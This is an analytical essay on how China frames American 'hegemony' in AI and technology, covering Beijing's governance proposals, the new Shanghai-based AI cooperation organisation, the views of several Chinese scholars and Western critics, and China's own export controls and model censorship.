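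When Chinese officials condemned hegemony in the 1970s, they often meant the Soviet Union's, and the United States willingly joined them. In the Shanghai Communiqué, issued during President Nixon's 1972 visit, the two governments declared that neither should seek hegemony in the Asia-Pacific region. Two years later Deng Xiaoping told the UN General Assembly that if China ever became a superpower that bullied others, the world's people should help the Chinese people overthrow it.

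Chinese leaders still promise never to seek hegemony, however strong their country becomes. By their definition, the promise means that a very powerful China would behave well, which is close to what Kagan claimed for the United States. Both sides think a state's character determines how it uses its power, but they disagree about which state has the better character. If Mearsheimer is right, Chinese officials have good reason to fear American dominance but are wrong to present China as an exception. Some of China's neighbours already doubt that China is an exception. At a regional meeting in Hanoi in 2010, the Chinese foreign minister, Yang Jiechi, told them that "China is a big country and other countries are small countries".

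### What Beijing has asked for

China's foreign ministry published *US Hegemony and Its Perils* in February 2023 (reprinted in China Daily, 2023). The paper accuses the United States of political, military, economic, technological and cultural hegemony and calls on it to give up its "hegemonic, domineering and bullying practices". It lists grievances but proposes no agreement.

Much of what the ministry says about technology is accurate. Washington did cut Huawei off from chips, press the Netherlands and Japan to restrict their exports, and eavesdrop on the German chancellor Angela Merkel. Two years before OpenAI began to promote "democratic AI", the ministry also complained that Washington put "democracy" labels on technology to justify a blockade.

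Other parts are exaggerated. The ministry blames American pressure in the 1980s for nearly driving Japanese chipmakers out of global competition and cutting their market share from 50 to 10 percent. Ronald Reagan did put 100 percent tariffs on some Japanese electronics in 1987. But the decline took about three decades, during which South Korean and Taiwanese rivals grew, and Japan is still a leading supplier of chipmaking chemicals and equipment. The ministry also calls the United States an "empire of hackers" without mentioning China's own hacking.

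In October 2023, a day after Washington tightened its chip controls, Xi Jinping announced a more constructive document, the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2023). The initiative calls for all countries to have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system, and for developing countries to have more say. It also calls for developers to make AI available under open-source terms and keep it under human control. It opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain.

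Kenya or Brazil could want most of this for its own reasons. But the last two demands would also rule out Amodei's entente and the American chip controls, so they would help China most. A country can still propose a fair rule that serves its own interests, as a small shop does when it asks for a law against price-fixing by large ones. Whether China would keep the rule once it had the power to coerce others is a better test than whether it benefits now.

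In July 2025, three days after the White House published its AI Action Plan, Premier Li Qiang presented a 13-point Global AI Governance Action Plan at a conference in Shanghai. It called for a UN-centred system and for helping developing countries pursue AI according to their own conditions. Li also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. According to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance at Fudan University, the conference drew more than 1,500 leading figures from 73 countries and regions.

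### A new organisation in Shanghai

Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding treaty on 16 July 2026 (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026)). António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, attended and said that "every nation needs a seat at the table" (Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026)). By November the organisation had 38 founding members, and China's legislature had ratified the treaty (Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026)). China was the first country to ratify it, and its foreign ministry was still describing the organisation as under construction (Yicai's *中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026)).

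The treaty takes effect after only three ratifications, as the law professor Magliveras (2026) explains in a review of its articles. A council of all members, with at least two-thirds attending, will decide by consensus or, if that fails, by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting.

| Members | Needed to hold a meeting | Votes needed if only that many attend and all vote |
|---|---|---|
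| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 |

Under these rules China has no veto, whereas the United States can block the IMF's most important decisions on its own. This is a real concession to equality, but China may not be giving up much. The organisation covers only civilian AI, so other members could not use it to restrain the Chinese army. It may accept money from companies and outside governments if the council approves, and Chinese companies could become large donors. One of its functions is to match members that need AI with members that can supply it, and China is by far the largest supplier among them. The American export programme has a similar purpose.

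SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, a briefing for European standards bodies, lists 37 WAICO members as of the summer. They include Russia, Iran and Belarus, but also Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya and South Africa. India, Japan and the EU member states are not on the list. A country can join without siding with China against the United States, and some members may be hedging. Most Kenyans view the United States favourably, and Vietnam, which joined soon after the signing, has a long territorial dispute with China.

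In its Global AI Governance Initiative, China supported talks on an AI institution within the UN framework. It later founded one outside the UN system (Caixin Global, 2026). Beijing can reply that the new body promises to support the UN's work and that the UN was moving slowly. American officials give similar reasons for working through smaller groups of countries.

### The reply to Amodei

In a September 2026 essay, Amodei asked for China's cooperation in slowing AI development while urging Washington to keep its chip controls. Two days later, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance and that all parties should work together. The state-run newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". In ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*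 (2026), Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked more specifically what cooperation on safety would look like if Washington also restricted China's computing power.

The Cold War is a partial counterexample, because the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their nuclear weapons while Western countries restricted technology exports to the Soviet bloc. But both superpowers already had enough weapons to refuse a bad deal. Despite Guo's slogans, the objection still has force because, under Amodei's plan, China would be negotiating from a weaker position with a country that intended to keep it there.

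Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing has addressed the related problem that safety claims can be read as bids for advantage. By Kydd's reasoning, a proposal is easier to believe if it also restricts the country making it. Amodei's plan would slow American companies too, but only as much as they could slow without losing their lead. China's proposals are no easier to believe, since they would end American export controls without putting a comparable limit on China.

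### Cai Cuihong's two accounts of American power

Cai Cuihong, a professor of American studies at Fudan University, set out a fuller theory in 2026 in Qiushi, the Communist Party's main journal (translated in full in Tracking People's Daily's *Cai Cuihong on the Nature & Harms of America's Digital Hegemony*). She defines digital hegemony as a few countries' use of their technological advantages to dominate the global order, and says it has four supports that strengthen each other. American chips and models are the foundation. American platforms spread this technology abroad, where users generate data that helps improve it. Trade rules and technical standards then make it hard for foreign governments to interfere. Washington calls these rules "open and free", she writes, and calls other countries' attempts to control their data "trade barriers".

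This argument is stronger than the foreign ministry's because it explains how dependence could grow even if no American official bullied anyone. It resembles Cox's account of how a leading state's interests come to look like common sense. Another Chinese study, *技术权力视角下美国对华技术竞争及中国应对*, similarly describes a contest over "interpretative power", which makes the other kinds of power look legitimate.

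Cai's evidence for the theory is uneven. She reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Google took 63 percent of the world's spending on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2025, which is good evidence of concentration. She accuses the United States of posing as local people online, and Reuters reported in 2024 that the American military had used fake accounts to spread doubts about Chinese vaccines in the Philippines. But to show that companies share data with the state, she cites a 2015 law that mainly covers voluntary reports of cyber threats. A 2008 law that let American agencies collect foreigners' messages from American companies would have been much stronger evidence. She also says that Washington pushes for free data flows at the World Trade Organization, though it withdrew its support for some proposals on data flows there in 2023.

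Cai's translator objects that she treats American companies and the American government as one actor. The two often disagree, as when Anthropic sued the Pentagon and Nvidia lobbied against export controls. Cai's example of Starlink, Elon Musk's satellite network, also supports this objection. In 2022 Musk refused a Ukrainian request to switch on coverage near Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. Ukraine's dependence was as serious as Cai suggests, but Ukraine depended on Musk as well as the American government.

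Cai acknowledges these divisions in an interview that August, published in English as Guancha.cn's *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026). She explains that the Defense Department worries about worst cases, while the Commerce Department also worries about lost sales. Nvidia wants to keep selling to China, Anthropic wants strict controls, and Meta favours openness. She thinks they all regard China as the main competitor and disagree only about how to compete. The Qiushi article may give a simpler picture partly because of its intended readers. Its translator thinks it was meant partly to justify spending on Chinese substitutes for American technology, even when Chinese companies would rather buy Nvidia's chips.

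In the interview she also admits that Chinese models trail the best American ones and that China is short of advanced chips. She says American pressure could push China to develop its own technology, but could also entrench the gap if China responded with wasteful or inferior substitutes. She adds that foreign users worry about the security of Chinese models and that China needs to earn their trust. She recommends that China become another option for middle powers such as France and Japan, without replacing their dependence on the United States with dependence on China.

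The two pieces also treat safety differently. In Qiushi, Cai complains that AI safety gets priority in global talks while developing countries' requests struggle to get on the agenda. In the interview, she calls preventing AI from causing military miscalculation the most urgent area for cooperation. She also suggests common methods for testing models, warnings about serious accidents, and a promise not to use AI to attack hospitals, power grids or nuclear plants. None of this would require either country to share its chips or its best models, so she had largely answered the question Lee asked a month later.

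### Yan Xuetong on keeping promises

Yan Xuetong, another Tsinghua scholar, is a realist who thinks morality is a source of power. In *Leadership and the Rise of Great Powers* (2019), he argues that a state leads for long only if others trust it. He classifies leading states by whether they keep their promises and whether they apply the same principles to everyone.

| | Same principles for all | Double standards |
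|---|---|---|
| **Keeps its promises** | Humane authority | Hegemony |
| **Breaks its promises** | Tyranny | Anemocracy (bullying the weak and giving way to the strong) |

Yan takes some of these terms from ancient Chinese thinkers, for whom a *ba*, or hegemon, was a strong ruler who kept faith with his allies. Hegemony in his sense is therefore much better than the hegemonism that Chinese officials condemn. It fits the United States during the Cold War fairly well, since it defended West Germany as promised but helped to overthrow Guatemala's elected government. Yan also disagrees with official policy in arguing that China should form alliances. He wants China to compete for leadership by being more trustworthy than the United States, whereas officials usually deny that any such competition exists.

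Waltz and Mearsheimer start from the distribution of power, but Yan thinks the quality of a country's leadership can change that distribution. In his formula, a country's overall strength is the sum of its military, economic and cultural resources, all multiplied by its political capability, which depends on its leadership. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the United States has resources of 100 and China has 80. If bad leadership reduces American political capability from 1 to 0.7 while China's stays at 1, American strength falls to 70, below China's 80.

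The same formula shows why a decisive AI lead would be dangerous. If AI raised American resources to 300, American strength would be 210 even with the poor multiplier, so the United States could neglect its promises and still dominate. Yan could answer that such dominance would not last. China's first imperial dynasty, the Qin, conquered all its rivals by 221 BC and collapsed about 15 years later. But the Qin needed millions of people to obey it, and Amodei fears that AI could free a government from that need.

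Yan's multiplier is also hard to measure before a country has risen or declined, which makes the theory difficult to test. Still, the theory is useful to both governments. By Yan's standard, Washington damaged its power when it went beyond the UN mandate in Libya, and Beijing would damage its power if it failed to do what it asks of others.

### How China uses its own leverage

China has often fallen short of that standard. In 2016, it rejected an international tribunal's ruling against its claims in the South China Sea. When Lithuania let Taiwan open an office under its own name in 2021, Lithuanian goods stopped clearing Chinese customs. Lithuania has fewer than three million people and had done nothing to threaten China's security. The customs blockage looks very much like the unilateral coercive measures that Xi's initiative later opposed.

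China's export controls increasingly resemble the American ones it condemns. In October 2025 China announced that some foreign-made products would need a Chinese licence if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of their value. The rule would have covered even sales between foreign countries, much as American rules cover foreign-made chips. China suspended it a month later as part of a truce with Washington. The rule would also have affected companies in countries that had no part in the dispute, though Chinese officials could call it retaliation. Cai describes China's position in rare earths only as a possible constraint on the American supply chain.

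This conduct badly weakens the claim that China would use dominance better, but it weakens the objection to American dominance much less. If China uses its hold over rare earths to pressure other countries, that is one more reason to expect the United States to do the same with chips.

Chinese AI models raise a different problem. China's 2023 rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and prevent content that endangers the state (Wang 2026, *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, published by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research organisation). Developers therefore filter their models' training data and answers. In tests, leading Chinese models have avoided questions about Tiananmen, Xinjiang and Taiwan or repeated the government's position.

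These limits can also affect foreign users. Wang cites a China Media Project study of a local-language chatbot in Uganda, probably Sunflower, built on Alibaba's Qwen 3. The chatbot repeated Beijing's preferred accounts of China and softened criticism of Uganda's own government. Some companies that adapted a DeepSeek model tried and failed to remove its political bias, and others did not try. Xi's initiative opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion, but Ugandans who use the chatbot get answers shaped by Chinese censorship, even if the Chinese government did not set out to influence them.

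A Ugandan developer therefore has to weigh this bias, which can be hard to find, against the risk that an American company cuts off access to a closed model. The bias is easier to address than dependence on the company, because developers can retrain a downloaded model and outside researchers can test it.

Wang's most important criticism is that the equality China promises would benefit governments but not necessarily their citizens. China's proposals mention equal rights for states and personal privacy, but make no commitment to free expression or access to information. Giving Belarus an equal say in Shanghai would not help Belarusian dissidents. Postcolonial critics of the rules-based order should take this seriously, because a fairer distribution of power among governments can leave their citizens as powerless as before. China's help can also come with political expectations. In an action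 plan for 2025 to 2027, African governments affirmed the one-China principle and said they were ready to support China on its "core interests".

### Gaining influence by giving code away

Liu Shaoshan, who directs a robotics research centre in Shenzhen, openly treats AI exports as a way to gain influence. His June 2025 proposal, *China's AI Gambit*, takes the early internet as its model. The American military funded TCP/IP, the internet's basic communication rules, and in 1983 required every computer on its network to use them. American researchers published free code for the rules and led the bodies that developed them further. Liu thinks this gave the United States a global mechanism of "discourse control".

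Liu wants China to do the same with AI in four steps. It would first attract adventurous users with models as good as the American ones, then win over more developers by publishing the code. Next it would build Chinese standards into exported products, so that buyers also adopted the standards. Finally, it would encourage Chinese engineers to work abroad and join the bodies that write technical rules. He admits that China's open-source community still has much less global reach than the American one.

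The third step closely resembles what Cai condemns as American lock-in. But Liu runs a company and was making a proposal, so his article is not proof of government policy. His example of TCP/IP is also partly reassuring, because the United States gained a great deal from it but so did everyone else, including the Chinese companies that built their businesses on it. Nobody could charge China for using it or forbid China to use it. If Chinese AI standards were equally open, other countries could benefit from them even though China promoted them for influence. Other countries would have more to fear if Chinese companies controlled later versions of the standards or if only Chinese hardware ran them well.

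### Are China's Western critics disinterested?

Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, see China's diplomacy as a bid for commercial advantage. They argue that if other countries copy Chinese rules, Chinese companies will find it easier to sell there, and American companies will face higher costs and awkward political demands. They also argue that Beijing has so far understood AI safety mainly as the safety of its regime. For example, a benchmark from a Chinese government research institute tests how models handle "sensitive politics", including territorial claims and history.

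Wong and Fedasiuk are probably right about the advantage. But they judge China's diplomacy largely by the harm it could do to American companies, and that harm is no reason for Indonesia to reject China's proposals. Chinese officials call American safety proposals a bid for monopoly, while Wong and Fedasiuk describe Chinese governance proposals as an attempt to win markets. Both descriptions can be accurate, but a third country can't judge from either whether the proposals would make it safer or richer.

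Wong and Fedasiuk partly concede the Chinese complaint in their advice to Washington. They want the United States to join multilateral talks on AI and help shape the rules, and they call it short-sighted to stand aside while China leads. Beijing has gained support among developing countries partly because it made an offer while American officials were rejecting global governance altogether.

The new organisation's members could find out how much the Chinese offer is worth by publishing who funds the organisation and which companies win contracts through its matching service. They could also ask China to let an independent panel hear appeals when it refuses a member an export licence. China would lose little by agreeing unless it wants to coerce them.
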